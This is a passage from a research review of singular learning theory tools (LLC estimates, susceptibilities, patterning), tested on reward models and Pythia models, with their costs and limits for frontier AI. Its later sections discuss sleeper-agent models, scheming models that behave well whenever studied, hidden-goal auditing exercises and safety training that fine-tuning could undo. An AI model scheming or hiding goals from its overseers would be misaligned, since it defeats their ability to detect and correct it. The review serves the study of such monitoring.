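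### Does the linear approximation hold?

The theory behind patterning applies to infinitesimal changes in the data, but the experiments used large ones. In the reward model, the formula predicts that the three losses will change by about +2, −1 and −2. A model that gave every answer the same score would have a loss of only 0.69, so these numbers can hardly be literal forecasts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet acknowledge this. They say that the theory gives a direction for the change, and that they found by experiment that the direction is useful for changes this large.

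A gentler setting, with a target of (4, −1, −2) and α = 100, did better in some ways. The predicted fall in the Hard loss was 40% as large, but Hard accuracy still rose by 9.2 points, 65% of the original gain. Easy accuracy fell by 6.8 points and RewardBench 2 accuracy by only 0.2, which is within the noise. This suggests that the stronger intervention had diminishing returns, although the two targets also differ in direction. A proper test would apply the same target at several small values of α and compare the predicted and measured changes in each loss. The unexpected fall in the LLC in the bracket experiment may have a similar cause, since Wang and Murfet replaced a large part of the incorrect examples.

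The sampler settings also suggest that the sampling may add little here. The localization strength was 50,000 and nβ was 300, so the pull toward the checkpoint outweighed the loss in every direction with curvature below about 167. If most directions are like this, the susceptibilities are close to simple products of gradients, which is what GradSim computes. GradSim predicted the effects of retraining less well in the image classifier, but it takes much less compute. Putting its scores through the same pseudo-inverse would show whether the sampling improves the results here.

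### Would a simpler method do as well?

Wang, Donoway and Murfet compared patterning with a baseline that set weights using only the difference in length between the two answers. The baseline overcorrected badly, with Easy accuracy falling to 46.3%, Hard accuracy rising to 72.0% and the RewardBench 2 score falling by 9.4 points. But the comparison came from a single run and was unfair, because the team tuned the strength of patterning but not that of the baseline. The baseline's weights fell by 2.5 for each standard deviation of extra length, whereas a straight line fitted to patterning's weights would fall by about 0.13. As a result, the baseline swapped the labels of most pairs in which the preferred answer was moderately longer than usual. The team notes that a milder version might work. Filtering would be simpler still, but discarding every pair in which the preferred answer is longer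 would remove more than half of a typical dataset.

The main outside comparison was with SteerRM, which uses a sparse autoencoder to find features for formatting and suppresses them when the reward model runs. In the standard setup, its best result was a change of −5.5 points on Easy, −0.2 on Normal and +10.3 on Hard. The fifteen-loss target gave almost the same result (−5.6, +0.6 and +10.2), although the two methods used different reward models. SteerRM requires no retraining. When its developers chose the features using RM-Bench itself, as patterning does, the gain on Hard reached 13.2 points.

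Other methods can reduce bias in reward models with few resources. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a correction applied after training that reduces simple biases using very little labeled data, without making the rewards less accurate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* fine-tunes preference models on synthetic pairs that contrast a biased answer with an unbiased one. This reduced one measure of bias from 20.5% to 10.0% and preserved overall performance on the original RewardBench. Neither result can be compared directly with those for patterning, because the tests were different.

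Collecting more data works far better where developers can afford it. An 8-billion-parameter model from the second Skywork series, trained on 26 million selected pairs, scored 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard. The 9-billion-parameter model reached only 57.0% on Hard, even with the refusal weights reset to 1. Patterning, however, is meant for cases where the set of pairs is fixed.

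Even careful selection of training data leaves biases that nobody looked for. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes using a language model to propose and refine possible biases, and reports that the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model often favors answers with redundant spacing or invented facts. Patterning could in principle target such biases once they are known, but someone would first have to build a test that measures them.

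## Measurements on billion-parameter language models

Furman and Lau checked LLC estimates for deep linear networks against exact values. Researchers cannot do this for large transformers, but they can compare the estimates with another measurement that should depend on the same geometry. Two studies have done this with the Pythia models. One compares the LLC with how much compression a model tolerates, and the other compares the geometry of single components with a circuit found by ablation and similar interventions. The 9-billion-parameter reward model was larger, but the experiment on it tested an intervention rather than the accuracy of the underlying sampling.

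### Compressibility as an outside check

A model with a low LLC has many nearby parameter settings that work almost as well, so storing its parameters imprecisely should do little harm. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a theorem and then tested it. Four of the five authors work at Timaeus, and the paper appeared in a journal in 2026.

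The theorem is about a sender who transmits n data points to a receiver with the same network architecture. The sender first describes one setting of the network, then sends the data in a code based on that network's predictions. A more precise description takes more bits but makes the data cheaper to send. Urdshals and colleagues proved that some code of this kind exceeds the ideal length by only

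λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n + constant.

These are the complexity terms of Watanabe's free energy. With a million examples, each unit of the LLC costs about 20 bits.

Practical compression works differently. The main method in the study is quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a few allowed values so that it takes fewer bits to store. Urdshals and colleagues connect this to the LLC with an informal argument. The rounding grid divides parameter space into small cubes, and they require a cube to have no more volume than the region where the loss rises by less than ε. This gives

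bits per parameter ≈ (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε),

where d is again the number of parameters.

Comparing volumes is not quite enough, because a cube with a small volume can still stick out of a thin region. For example, if the loss is w₁², a second parameter w₂ has no effect, and the tolerance ε is 0.0001, then the LLC is 1/2 and the formula gives 3.3 bits per parameter, or a grid spacing of about 0.1. Rounding w₁ on that grid can move it by 0.05, which raises the loss by 25 times the tolerance. The formula's total of 6.6 bits would be enough if w₁ got nearly all of them, but uniform rounding splits them evenly. The argument is therefore a reason to expect models with a higher LLC to be less compressible, but it doesn't give a reliable number of bits.

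### Where the relation held and where it broke

The experiment used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, saved between steps 2,000 and 90,000 of training. For each checkpoint, Urdshals and colleagues found the smallest number of rounding intervals that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. This threshold is loose, since it allows the model's typical probability for the correct token to fall by up to 39%, but other thresholds gave curves of similar shape.

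As a model trained, its estimated LLC rose and it needed finer rounding. Straight lines accounted for at least 98% of the variation in this relationship (R² ≥ 0.98), but the fits left out some checkpoints. The formula also predicts a linear relationship with the number of bits, while the results section describes a linear relationship with the number of intervals, which grows exponentially with the bits. The two are hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

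Other kinds of compression gave weaker results:

| Method | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range of values chosen to minimize loss | Close to linear over selected checkpoints |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Same direction, worse linear fits |
| Replacing matrices with products of smaller ones | Mostly as expected, but flat late in training at 6.9 billion parameters |
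| Noise in proportion to each weight | Mostly as expected |
| Noise of equal size in every weight | No simple relation |
| Removing attention heads at random, then retraining | Loss curves too irregular to compare |

The main weakness of this evidence is that both measurements depend on training time. In all but the three smallest models, the estimated LLC rose smoothly with the training step, and Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting compressibility against the step gives similar curves. Any quantity that rises steadily during training would probably have fitted the compressibility data well too. A stronger test would compare models trained for equally long that differ in LLC, for example because they learned from different data.

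Some correlation would also be expected even if singularities played no role, because rounding and the sampler both move each weight slightly, and both procedures measure how much the loss rises. A plain bowl-shaped loss that grew steeper during training would raise both numbers. The study therefore gives good evidence that the estimates track how sensitive a large model is to changes in its weights. Showing that they track degeneracy in particular would require comparing them with the Fisher information at the same checkpoints, which the paper does not do.

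The absolute values of the LLC estimates are clearly wrong. Urdshals and colleagues report estimates in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and call these values unrealistic. If a 6.9-billion-parameter model really had an LLC of 500, the compression formula would allow it to be stored in about 500 bits at their loss threshold.

Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300 and nβ = 30 because the theoretically justified temperature did not give stable estimates. When Cullen and colleagues varied only the sampler's settings on one trained network, the estimate changed log-linearly with γ. Urdshals and colleagues kept nβ and γ fixed and compared checkpoints of the same model, assuming that the bias from these settings doesn't change much during training. A single estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip.

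### A circuit found without geometry

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) made a harder comparison in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied Pythia-1B at all 154 public checkpoints. They work at the University of California, Los Angeles, so their study is also a rare test of the program's methods by outside researchers.

Ji and colleagues tested Pythia-1B on closing nested brackets of four types. After "( [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket has to be ")". A simple algorithm finds the correct answer by keeping a stack of the brackets still open and closing the most recent one. This gives exact values for everything the network might need to represent. Pythia-1B gave the right closing bracket 59.5% of the time, and most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually also legal continuations. Among the four closing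 brackets alone, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

The model's 144 components are 128 attention heads and 16 MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Using ablations and other standard tools, Ji and colleagues assigned 26 of these components to a five-stage circuit. The stages encode the current bracket, update the stack, read off the type of bracket needed, turn it into a closing bracket and shape the final prediction.

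In a test of the circuit on new strings, removing 24 directions that represent the stack from the components that write them cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This evidence doesn't use the loss landscape, so the circuit can serve as an independent reference.

Components also changed roles during training. On a version of the task with two bracket types, ablating one head in the eighth layer hurt performance at step 1,000 but improved it at step 32,000. A useful geometric measurement should track such changes.

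### A region where predictions stay the same

An LLC estimate is supposed to describe the parameters near a checkpoint, so the sampler must not wander off to a different model. Ji and colleagues made this requirement explicit. They accept a displacement of one component's parameters only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is at most 0.02 between the old and new predictions.
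- The loss changes by at most 0.1 and accuracy by at most two percentage points.
- No weight matrix moves by more than half its typical size, averaged over its entries.

The limits on predictions apply both at closing brackets and over all positions. The displacement must also meet the conditions at half and a quarter of its full length.

They then ran plain SGLD, as implemented in Timaeus's DevInterp library, to see whether its chains stayed in this region. They sampled five components and the whole model at four checkpoints (24 conditions), with two chains of 160 steps in each. They set the localization strength to the library's standard value of 100. The table gives medians at the end of the chains.

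| nβ | Step size | Displacement, in typical weight sizes | KL divergence | Chains inside the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 636 | 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 1.56 | 0 of 48 |
| 636 | 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 3.20 | 0 of 48 |
| 1,700 | 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 2.24 | 0 of 48 |
| 1,700 | 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 3.53 | 0 of 48 |

The size of the weights explains the failure. With γ = 100, the pull toward the checkpoint allows a standard deviation of 0.1 in a flat direction, but a typical weight in Pythia-1B is only about 0.02. Limiting the standard deviation to 5% of a typical weight would require a γ of about 700,000. When Ji and colleagues raised γ to a million, all 48 chains stayed inside the region, but the pull was so strong that the loss had almost no influence and the chains were just sampling the prior, here random noise around the checkpoint.

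Most of the estimates also had the wrong sign. Depending on the setting, they were negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 conditions, with medians of −172 and −544 at the smaller step size. Pythia-1B had learned to predict ordinary text, so its parameters were not at a minimum of the loss on bracket strings, and the sampler's gradient steps trained the model on the task. For the whole model at the final checkpoint, the loss on closing brackets fell from 1.38 to 0.81 at the smaller step size and nβ = 636.

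This doesn't show that every published estimate for a large model is wrong, because the chains were short and the model had never been trained on the task. Urdshals and colleagues measured the loss on text like Pythia's training data, where the slope should be smaller. They also used an adaptive sampler, which scales its noise differently, so the displacement can't be calculated from γ alone. But their γ of 300 is also far below 700,000, and they don't report how far the weights moved or how much the predictions changed. Recording both would take little extra computation.

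Estimates can still be informative when the sampler leaves the region. In an earlier sweep of every component and checkpoint, Ji and colleagues used a much weaker pull toward the starting weights. By the end of a chain on the final model, the loss was 10.6, close to the 10.8 from guessing uniformly among all tokens. Even so, a component's estimates over training correlated at 0.46 with how well the network represented the distance to the last open bracket, after controls for loss, weight size and training step. For changes between neighboring checkpoints, the correlation was only 0.02. The estimates therefore followed the broad course of development but could not show when particular changes happened.

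### Splitting the estimate into Fisher and quartic parts

Because the sampler kept leaving the region, Ji and colleagues drew random displacements directly and checked each one. They measured the loss as the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes the checkpoint an exact minimum. Furman and Lau achieved the same effect by replacing the labels with the network's own outputs.

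Suppose the displacement in each direction is random with standard deviation r, in units of typical weight size. The average rise in loss is then

r²·A + r⁴·B + smaller terms.

A is half the Fisher trace, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. B is the quartic coefficient, which measures the first departure from a bowl shape. The cubic term cancels because each displacement is tried with both signs. To isolate B, Ji and colleagues subtracted four times the average rise at r/2 from the average rise at r, which removes the Fisher part exactly and leaves ¾·r⁴·B.

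At the end of training, one of the circuit's attention heads had A = 0.050 and B = 0.028, so at r = 0.1 the quartic part adds 0.6% to the Fisher part. At step 2,000, an MLP block in the third layer had A = 0.344 and B = 2.80, so the quartic part adds 8% at the same r.

An LLC estimate multiplies the average rise in loss by nβ, but a large nβ also keeps the samples from moving far in steep directions. In the earlier formula for a quadratic loss, which accounts for both effects, each direction with curvature μ adds ½·nβμ/(nβμ + γ), where γ is now 1/r². Ji and colleagues computed the distribution of curvatures for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints, so they could calculate the Fisher part of the estimate at any setting without sampling.

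When nβ/γ was around 10 or less, the estimate was proportional to the Fisher trace. At larger ratios it grew more slowly and became a count of the directions with curvature above γ/(nβ). At the final checkpoint, the estimate was 28% of the value expected from proportionality at a ratio of 10,000, and 4% at a ratio of a million.

The estimates kept rising as nβ/γ grew, whereas estimates approaching a true LLC would level off. Raising the ratio from 10,000 to 100,000 multiplied the estimate by about four, and raising it to a million multiplied it by about four again. The next two tenfold increases multiplied it by 6.7 and 8.4. The curvatures fall gradually toward zero, with no gap separating the directions that matter from the rest, much as Vaintrob had described for the singular values of real weight matrices. The estimate therefore depended on the chosen resolution at every scale Ji and colleagues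 could reach.

The quartic part contributed almost nothing to the LLC estimate, with a median share of 0.032% at a ratio of 10,000 and r = 0.0125. Within the region, the estimate was therefore very close to the Fisher count.

Part of this result is built into the test, because any smooth loss with some curvature is approximately quadratic close to its minimum. In the settings where the draws could be trusted, the quartic share grew with distance, reaching 2.4% at r = 0.2 and 9.5% at r = 0.4, although most components had some draws outside the region at r = 0.4. A perfectly degenerate direction would also have been hard to detect with this test. A direction with loss c·w⁴ contributes its full 1/4 only when nβ·c·r⁴ is well above 1. Here nβ·r⁴ was about 1.6, and the whole quartic coefficient of a typical head was below 0.1 by the end of training. Such directions may exist, but they would have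 added very little to an estimate at this scale.

### Does the geometry agree with the circuit?

Ji and colleagues expected components that matter more to the task to be more tightly constrained, meaning that the loss rises faster when their parameters change. They measured each component's importance by setting its output to zero and computing the resulting KL divergence. They tested whether changes in a component's geometry between neighboring checkpoints tracked changes in its importance, controlling for the loss, weight size and training step.

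They compared three geometric quantities: the Fisher trace, the count at nβ/γ = 1,000,000, and the gain Fisher, which is the curvature when one scales a component's whole output slightly up or down. The table gives median correlations. The last column pairs each component's geometry with the median importance of all components instead of its own importance.

| Quantity | Own importance, all 144 | Own importance, 26 in the circuit | Own importance, other 118 | Median importance |
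|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace correlation (0.51) was positive for 97% of components, and Ji and colleagues got nearly the same result when they retested 33 components on a second batch of strings. But a component's Fisher trace tracked the median importance of all components almost as well as it tracked that component's own importance. Most of the agreement is therefore a trend across the whole model, and the agreement was hardly stronger inside the circuit than outside. Someone watching only the Fisher trace might notice that the model was changing but could not reliably tell which components were responsible.

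The count of constrained directions is the closest of the three to an LLC and is much more specific to each component, but it barely tracked the circuit's own components. A simple example from the paper shows why. Suppose a component has one parameter θ, currently equal to 1, and outputs a number with mean sθ and unit variance. The LLC is 1/2 whatever the value of s, but setting θ to zero has an effect of s²/2, which can be very small or very large. Once training has fixed the directions a component uses, the component can become more important just by having a stronger effect along them, which a count does not measure.

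The gain Fisher worked best by far, but it is nearly an ablation itself. Scaling an output down by 5% is a milder form of removing it, so a high correlation is not surprising. Once Ji and colleagues controlled for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with importance (0.07).

Ji and colleagues also looked for the source of the changes in the Fisher trace by building hybrid models that took some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. A component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change, later parts of the network for 44%, and earlier parts, which supply its input, for 35%. A component's refined LLC curve could likewise rise or fall mainly because other components have changed.

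**Rankings at the end of training.** Ji and colleagues estimated each component's LLC at the final checkpoint, using a sampler that avoids numerical bias by rejecting some steps. The estimates ranked the components much as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64 overall, 0.80 among the MLP blocks and 0.51 among the heads. On brackets in natural text, the overall correlation fell to 0.16, and the correlation among heads was slightly negative.

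The natural-text result is less certain because it comes from only 177 closing brackets and the circuit was identified on synthetic strings. The circuit still matters to some extent on natural text, since removing the stack directions lowered accuracy there from 83.6% to 58.2%.

When Ji and colleagues perturbed every weight by the same absolute amount, instead of in proportion to the typical size of the weights in its matrix, the correlations rose to 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. The new setting also changed the size of the perturbations, so scaling may not explain the whole increase. Still, the estimates depended on parameter scaling, which the exact LLC does not. At the original settings, nβ/γ was only 10, and the estimates ranked components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did (correlation 0.997).

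These results all come from one model on one synthetic task, which it performs only moderately well. A model whose training included the task would be closer to a minimum and might have a more distinct circuit. The study also cannot show whether geometry would reveal a circuit whose location was not already known.

### What does the LLC add to Fisher information?

In these measurements on Pythia-1B, the LLC estimate adds very little to the information in the full set of Fisher curvatures. The Fisher trace alone can differ from the LLC estimate, which affects how to interpret earlier comparisons. Suppose one component has a single direction with curvature 100 and another has ten directions with curvature 1. Their traces are 100 and 10, but at nβ/γ = 100 their LLC estimates are about 0.5 and 5, so the order reverses even though both losses are exactly quadratic.

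Hoogland and colleagues found that the LLC and the Hessian trace moved in different directions in a regression transformer. This rules out the trace as a substitute for the LLC, but another summary of curvature might still work. The fair baseline is the count computed from all the curvatures at the sampler's own settings, which nobody had used before Ji and colleagues. Applying it to the small transformers would show whether explaining their developmental stages requires singular learning theory or only a better summary of curvature.

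In principle the LLC can still detect things that curvature cannot. Another of the paper's examples is f(a, b) = a + b − ab at a = b = 1. Setting either parameter to zero leaves f equal to 1, so ablating them one at a time has no effect, but setting both to zero changes f to 0. If u and v are the displacements of a and b from 1, the squared error is u²v², the cross-shaped loss from the earlier examples. Its curvature at that point is zero in every direction, and the LLC of each parameter alone is also zero, but the joint LLC is 1/2.

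Real networks have backups of this kind. At step 32,000 of Pythia-1B's training, ablating all eight first-layer heads together lowered the correct bracket's score relative to a wrong one by 2.80, while the effects of ablating them one at a time added up to only 0.08. Over training, the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with the sum of their separate effects (0.71) but not with their joint effect (0.03). At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimate for the eight heads together was 5.8% below the sum of their separate estimates. Ordinary curvature can produce such a gap when several heads constrain the same output, so the gap isn't evidence of a singularity either.

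Ji and colleagues did find one association that went beyond the Fisher information. For pairs of components, they measured how much a small change in one alters the network's response to the other. Over training, this interaction curvature correlated weakly with the part of the effect of ablating both components that linear responses could not explain. The correlation was 0.14 to 0.16 for pairs in the circuit, across three independent batches of strings, and about 0.05 for control pairs. The measurement uses small changes in the two components' outputs and does not require posterior sampling.

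## What use on frontier models would require

Ji and colleagues had to map one of Pythia-1B's circuits by other means before they could find out what the model's geometry meant. A developer watching a frontier model for dangerous changes would have no such map. The developer would also need results during training, for behavior nobody had thought to test.

### The proposed uses and how far researchers have tested them

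At its founding in 2023, Timaeus hoped to create "understanding-based evals", which would judge a model by how it works as well as what it does. In February 2025, Timaeus described more specific projects, two of them with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It aimed to show concrete safety improvements for frontier models within 6 to 12 months. The table lists the main proposals.

| Proposed use | Closest test so far | Still untested |
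|---|---|---|
| Detecting the onset of a dangerous capability or of deception | LLC curves matched afterward to known skills in small transformers; geometry compared with a known circuit in Pythia-1B | A forecast made in advance; any dangerous or deceptive behavior |
| Flagging anomalous inputs | Apparently none | The whole idea |
| Predicting behavior on unfamiliar inputs | LLC comparisons between two known solutions in small transformers | A language model |
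| Shaping values through data | Less style bias in a reward model with 9 billion parameters | Honesty or any other value; a model that acts |
| Measuring how deeply safety training has changed a model | Apparently none | The whole idea |
| Telling memorized test answers from real ability | Small transformers that either memorize or generalize | A standard test of a language model |
| Estimating how far a thief could compress stolen weights | Compression of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters | A frontier model |

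**Detecting onset.** UK AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* lists as an open question whether the LLC, measured during pretraining or fine-tuning, can predict later changes in capability or honesty. In 2024 Murfet planned to apply LLC estimates to "sleeper agents", models that researchers have trained to hide bad behavior until a trigger appears. These models would be a good test because the researchers know what is hidden, but no results seem to have followed.

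Timaeus hopes to develop mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag cases where a network produces a normal-looking answer by an unusual mechanism. Susceptibilities are a natural starting point because they give every token a list of responses, which a detector could compare with those of ordinary tokens. Scoring would be slow, since with 100 posterior samples for each of 100 components, each new input would take about 10,000 evaluations of the network.

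**Predicting behavior.** In the 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland said that interpretability should at least be able to tell a deceptive model from an aligned one when both behave the same in training. The bracket experiment is a small version of this problem, but Wang and Murfet could sort their networks by testing them on the omitted sequences. An equivalent test for a deceptive model would require a situation in which it stops acting aligned, and finding one is the main difficulty.

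The theory might also correct arguments about which goals training tends to produce. Some alignment researchers argue that training favors solutions with short descriptions, and that certain dangerous goals have short descriptions. Murfet told AXRP that this is wrong about what a Bayesian learner prefers. He and a student studied a learner whose parameters encode the program of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. They found that the posterior balances brevity against robustness, so it can favor a longer program that still works when some steps go wrong. Murfet said that this setting isn't directly analogous to a neural network, though he thinks backup attention heads may reflect a similar preference.

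**Shaping values.** The reward-model study by Wang and colleagues treats style bias as a litmus test, because developers who cannot steer something this simple have little reason to expect to steer anything consequential. The study didn't examine a language model trained with the reward model's scores. Patterning also needs a benchmark for whatever it changes, and nobody has a reliable one for a model's hidden goals. UK AISI suggests using susceptibilities to find which changes to the training data would bring out a chosen behavior, which might help researchers identify the contexts in which a model behaves badly.

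On the AXRP podcast, Murfet gave a reason to worry that safety training is shallow. Arithmetic and planning explain many patterns in the world, so training may embed them deeply in a model. The behavior that developers add with RLHF explains far fewer, so it may be the first to break when the data change. Testing this requires a measure of how well a structure in the model survives such a change. Murfet thought singular learning theory could supply one, but said in 2024 that it could not do so yet. If it does, researchers could check whether the measure predicts which safety-trained models stop refusing harmful requests soonest under further fine-tuning.

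### Has any study found an unknown danger?

No published study appears to have used these methods to discover a safety-relevant change in a language model that researchers did not already know about.

The closest example is the hidden decline in performance on unusually large inputs in Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer. The falling LLC was a reason to look for a problem, but it was found by testing the model on large inputs. In the reward model, a benchmark showed the drop in accuracy on harmless questions that sound alarming, and the patterning weights then helped to explain it. The multigram circuit was a real discovery, but it is used for closing brackets and poses no danger.

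Levine reports that estimators related to the LLC have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion parameters. Some of them could matter for safety, but working out what each one does would have to be automated because there are so many.

### What would the sampling cost?

Timaeus found that a few hundred samples from a handful of chains often give consistent measurements even in large models, and that the number of samples needed grows much more slowly than the model. If that number stays constant, the cost grows in proportion to the parameters the model uses for each token. On that assumption, two published costs give a rough estimate for a model that uses a trillion parameters per token and has 10,000 attention heads, with an Nvidia H200 chip priced at $3 per hour.

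| Measurement at one checkpoint | Published cost | Cost at a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LLC of the whole model | 3.5 chip-hours at 6.9 billion parameters | About 510 chip-hours, or $1,500 |
| Susceptibilities of every attention head | $5,000 for 384 heads at 1.4 billion parameters | About $93 million |

The whole-model LLC is cheap to estimate. One estimate would take about four hours on 128 chips, so a laboratory could have the result while training continued. Estimates for a thousand checkpoints would cost about $1.5 million. Training such a model on 20 trillion tokens would take roughly 80 million chip-hours, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, so the thousand estimates would add about 0.6% to the compute.

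The cost of measuring every head grows faster with model size, because both the number of heads and the cost of each one increase. The $93 million figure may be too high. Baker and colleagues' estimates rose only 2.5-fold between Pythia models that differ 3.4-fold in size, and continuing that trend gives about $18 million per checkpoint. Measuring 1% of the heads would cost between $180,000 and $930,000, but researchers would have to choose the heads before knowing where the danger is.

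All of these figures assume that chains of the published length are good enough. They may not be, since plain SGLD left the region of unchanged predictions in Pythia-1B, and the LLC estimates for the larger Pythia models were far too low to take literally. Timaeus also notes that sampling takes more memory than training. The sampler has to store the starting weights as well as the current ones, and an adaptive sampler also needs the gradients and a running average of their size. For a model with a trillion total parameters, these four sets of numbers would take 16 terabytes at four bytes per number, which is the memory of more than 100 H200 chips.

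### Weights, checkpoints and outside evaluators

Sampling requires the weights, the ability to compute gradients, and a representative sample of the training data. Tracking a model's development also requires checkpoints from throughout training. Pythia provides all of this, which is why so much of the work uses it. Companies that release a model's weights often release only the final version, and companies that sell access to a closed model don't release any weights.

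No frontier laboratory appears to have published any use of the program's methods. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists safety papers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, none of them on singular learning theory. The lists are selective, and a laboratory could be using the methods privately.

METR and Apollo Research, two organizations that evaluate AI systems, have tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Testing a model's behavior requires much less access than sampling around its weights. To use the program's methods, outside evaluators would need the weights, the checkpoints and enough computing power for sampling. They would also need a reason to choose these methods over established ones, and no one has demonstrated the methods on a safety problem.

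Timaeus, the program's main group, has since become part of Resolution, a larger nonprofit founded in 2026 by researchers from Timaeus and AISI's alignment team. Murfet and Hoogland are on its founding team. Resolution expects that it may need strong security before laboratories will share their best models, and that a laboratory may not always be free to share them. Working inside a laboratory would have solved this access problem, but Resolution chose independence so that it could speak out if it finds that alignment is hard, and because it thinks safety research inside the laboratories has narrowed to too few approaches.

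### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models use mixture-of-experts layers, in which a small network called a router sends each token to only a few of the layer's blocks, called experts. The models in the program's main experiments, including Pythia and Gemma 2, run every block on every token.

The estimator can miss experts that are rarely active. Suppose an expert handles one token in a thousand, and some direction in its weights has a curvature of 1 on those tokens. In the average loss, the curvature is only 0.001. With nβ = 100 and γ = 1, the formula for a quadratic loss implies that this direction contributes 0.045 to the estimated LLC, compared with 0.495 if the expert handled every token. An expert that specialized in a rare and dangerous subject could therefore form with almost no effect on the LLC of the whole model. Measuring the LLC on text about that subject would fix this,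 provided someone knew which subject to choose.

Watanabe's theorems also assume that the loss is analytic, and so has no jumps. Routing violates this assumption because a small change in the weights can switch a token from one expert to another and make the loss jump. Researchers could hold the routing fixed while they sample, but they would then miss any degeneracy that involves the router.

### Post-training by reinforcement learning

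UK AISI asked how theories of training can handle reinforcement learning, where the data change as the model improves, and knew of no earlier work on the question. Elliott and colleagues have since extended the free-energy formula to this setting, but they tested it on a simulated mouse rather than a frontier model.

Their method reweights old trajectories, which gets harder as trajectories get longer. Suppose a small displacement shifts the log-probability of each token by about 0.01 in a random direction. Over an answer of 10,000 tokens, the shifts partly cancel and typically total about 1, which reduces the effective sample size to about 37% of the original. If the typical shift per token is 0.05, the total is about 5 and the effective sample size falls to about one 70-billionth of the original. The sampler would then need fresh answers at nearly every step, and long answers are slow to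 generate.

It is also unclear which loss to use when estimating the LLC of a post-trained model, and each choice would give a different value. The checkpoint is probably no longer near a minimum of the original text-prediction loss, and the reward may come from several sources that changed during the run.

### Gradual changes with no clear plateau

The stage-finding method needs flat points in the LLC curve, but in the larger Pythia models the curve rose smoothly. Pythia-1B also learned to match brackets gradually. Murfet acknowledged on the AXRP podcast that it was still unclear whether phases and phase transitions matter in very large models.

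A model can change suddenly even when its overall LLC curve looks smooth. Suppose a model acquires 1,000 skills at scattered times and each adds 5 to the LLC. One skill is then 0.1% of the total, and a random error of 1% in the estimate would hide it. This is the argument for measuring the LLC of single components or on chosen kinds of data. But a developer who examines thousands of component curves needs a rule for deciding which changes to investigate. If one curve in a thousand gave a false alarm at any checkpoint, 10,000 curves would produce ten false alarms per checkpoint on average.

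### From "the structure changed" to "the model has a bad goal"

Even if all of this worked and a developer saw a clear change in one group of attention heads, the change could mean that the model had learned to deceive its overseers or to format tables. Ji and colleagues point out that geometry alone does not show which computation has changed. The developer would need to find the inputs that depend on those heads, form a hypothesis about what the heads compute, and test it by ablation. If this revealed a circuit that represents deception, the model might still be using it to write fiction or to recognize lies. Showing that the circuit serves a goal would require evidence of how it affects the model's choices across many situations.

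Resolution concedes that singular learning theory cannot tell developers what behavior to aim for, though it might show them when to intervene in training. It suggests that scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check, could provide that target.

A realistic test already exists for part of this task. Barez and colleagues describe an exercise in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. A team using susceptibilities could enter such an exercise, and researchers could compare its success with that of teams using other tools.

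### Is theory worth the wait?

In an online exchange in 2024, Murfet argued that people should not judge the program only by its experimental results. He said that once experiments have confirmed a fundamental theory, each result supports many more conclusions than an isolated finding can. He thought the machine-learning literature was full of one-off experiments that had led nowhere. He also pointed to his mid-2023 prediction, based on the free-energy formula, that networks should go through stages where the loss stays roughly constant while the LLC falls. Hoogland and colleagues later reported three stages with a falling LLC, one in the language model and two in the regression transformer.

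Murfet deserves some credit for naming a surprising kind of stage before anyone had seen it, but he didn't predict when such stages would occur or what would change in them. As with grokking, the formula doesn't explain why a network would reach the simpler solution late.

A sceptic in the same exchange replied that the experiments showed the theory could make correct predictions, but not that it was useful, since researchers could have answered each question by checking directly. The sceptic would change their mind if the theory noticeably improved predictions of what models do. Murfet accepted that there was not yet proof of the theory's practical value.

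Murfet's principle is sound, but only within the range of what has been confirmed. A confirmed link between susceptibilities and bracket rules doesn't support conclusions about deception in a model trained by reinforcement learning. His case is stronger where direct checking is impossible. A model that was really scheming might behave well whenever researchers studied it, and nobody has a confirmed example to practice on. The sceptic agreed that tools for such models would need to rely on very general properties, and that finding these would take fundamental scientific progress.

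In her review of the original agenda, Vanessa Kosoy found it one of the most interesting in alignment because it tackles deep learning directly with a powerful mathematical tool and balances theory and experiment well. Apart from the two missing pieces, her reservation was that it centered on phase transitions. She would have centered it on generalization, which matters for alignment whether or not learning happens in jumps. To bring the theory closer to practice, she suggested replacing ideal Bayesian learning with a sampling algorithm that a computer can run, and looking for a geometric quantity that determines how long the algorithm takes to converge. She thought singular learning theory would become the theory for understanding deep learning if researchers found both missing pieces.

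### Is there enough time?

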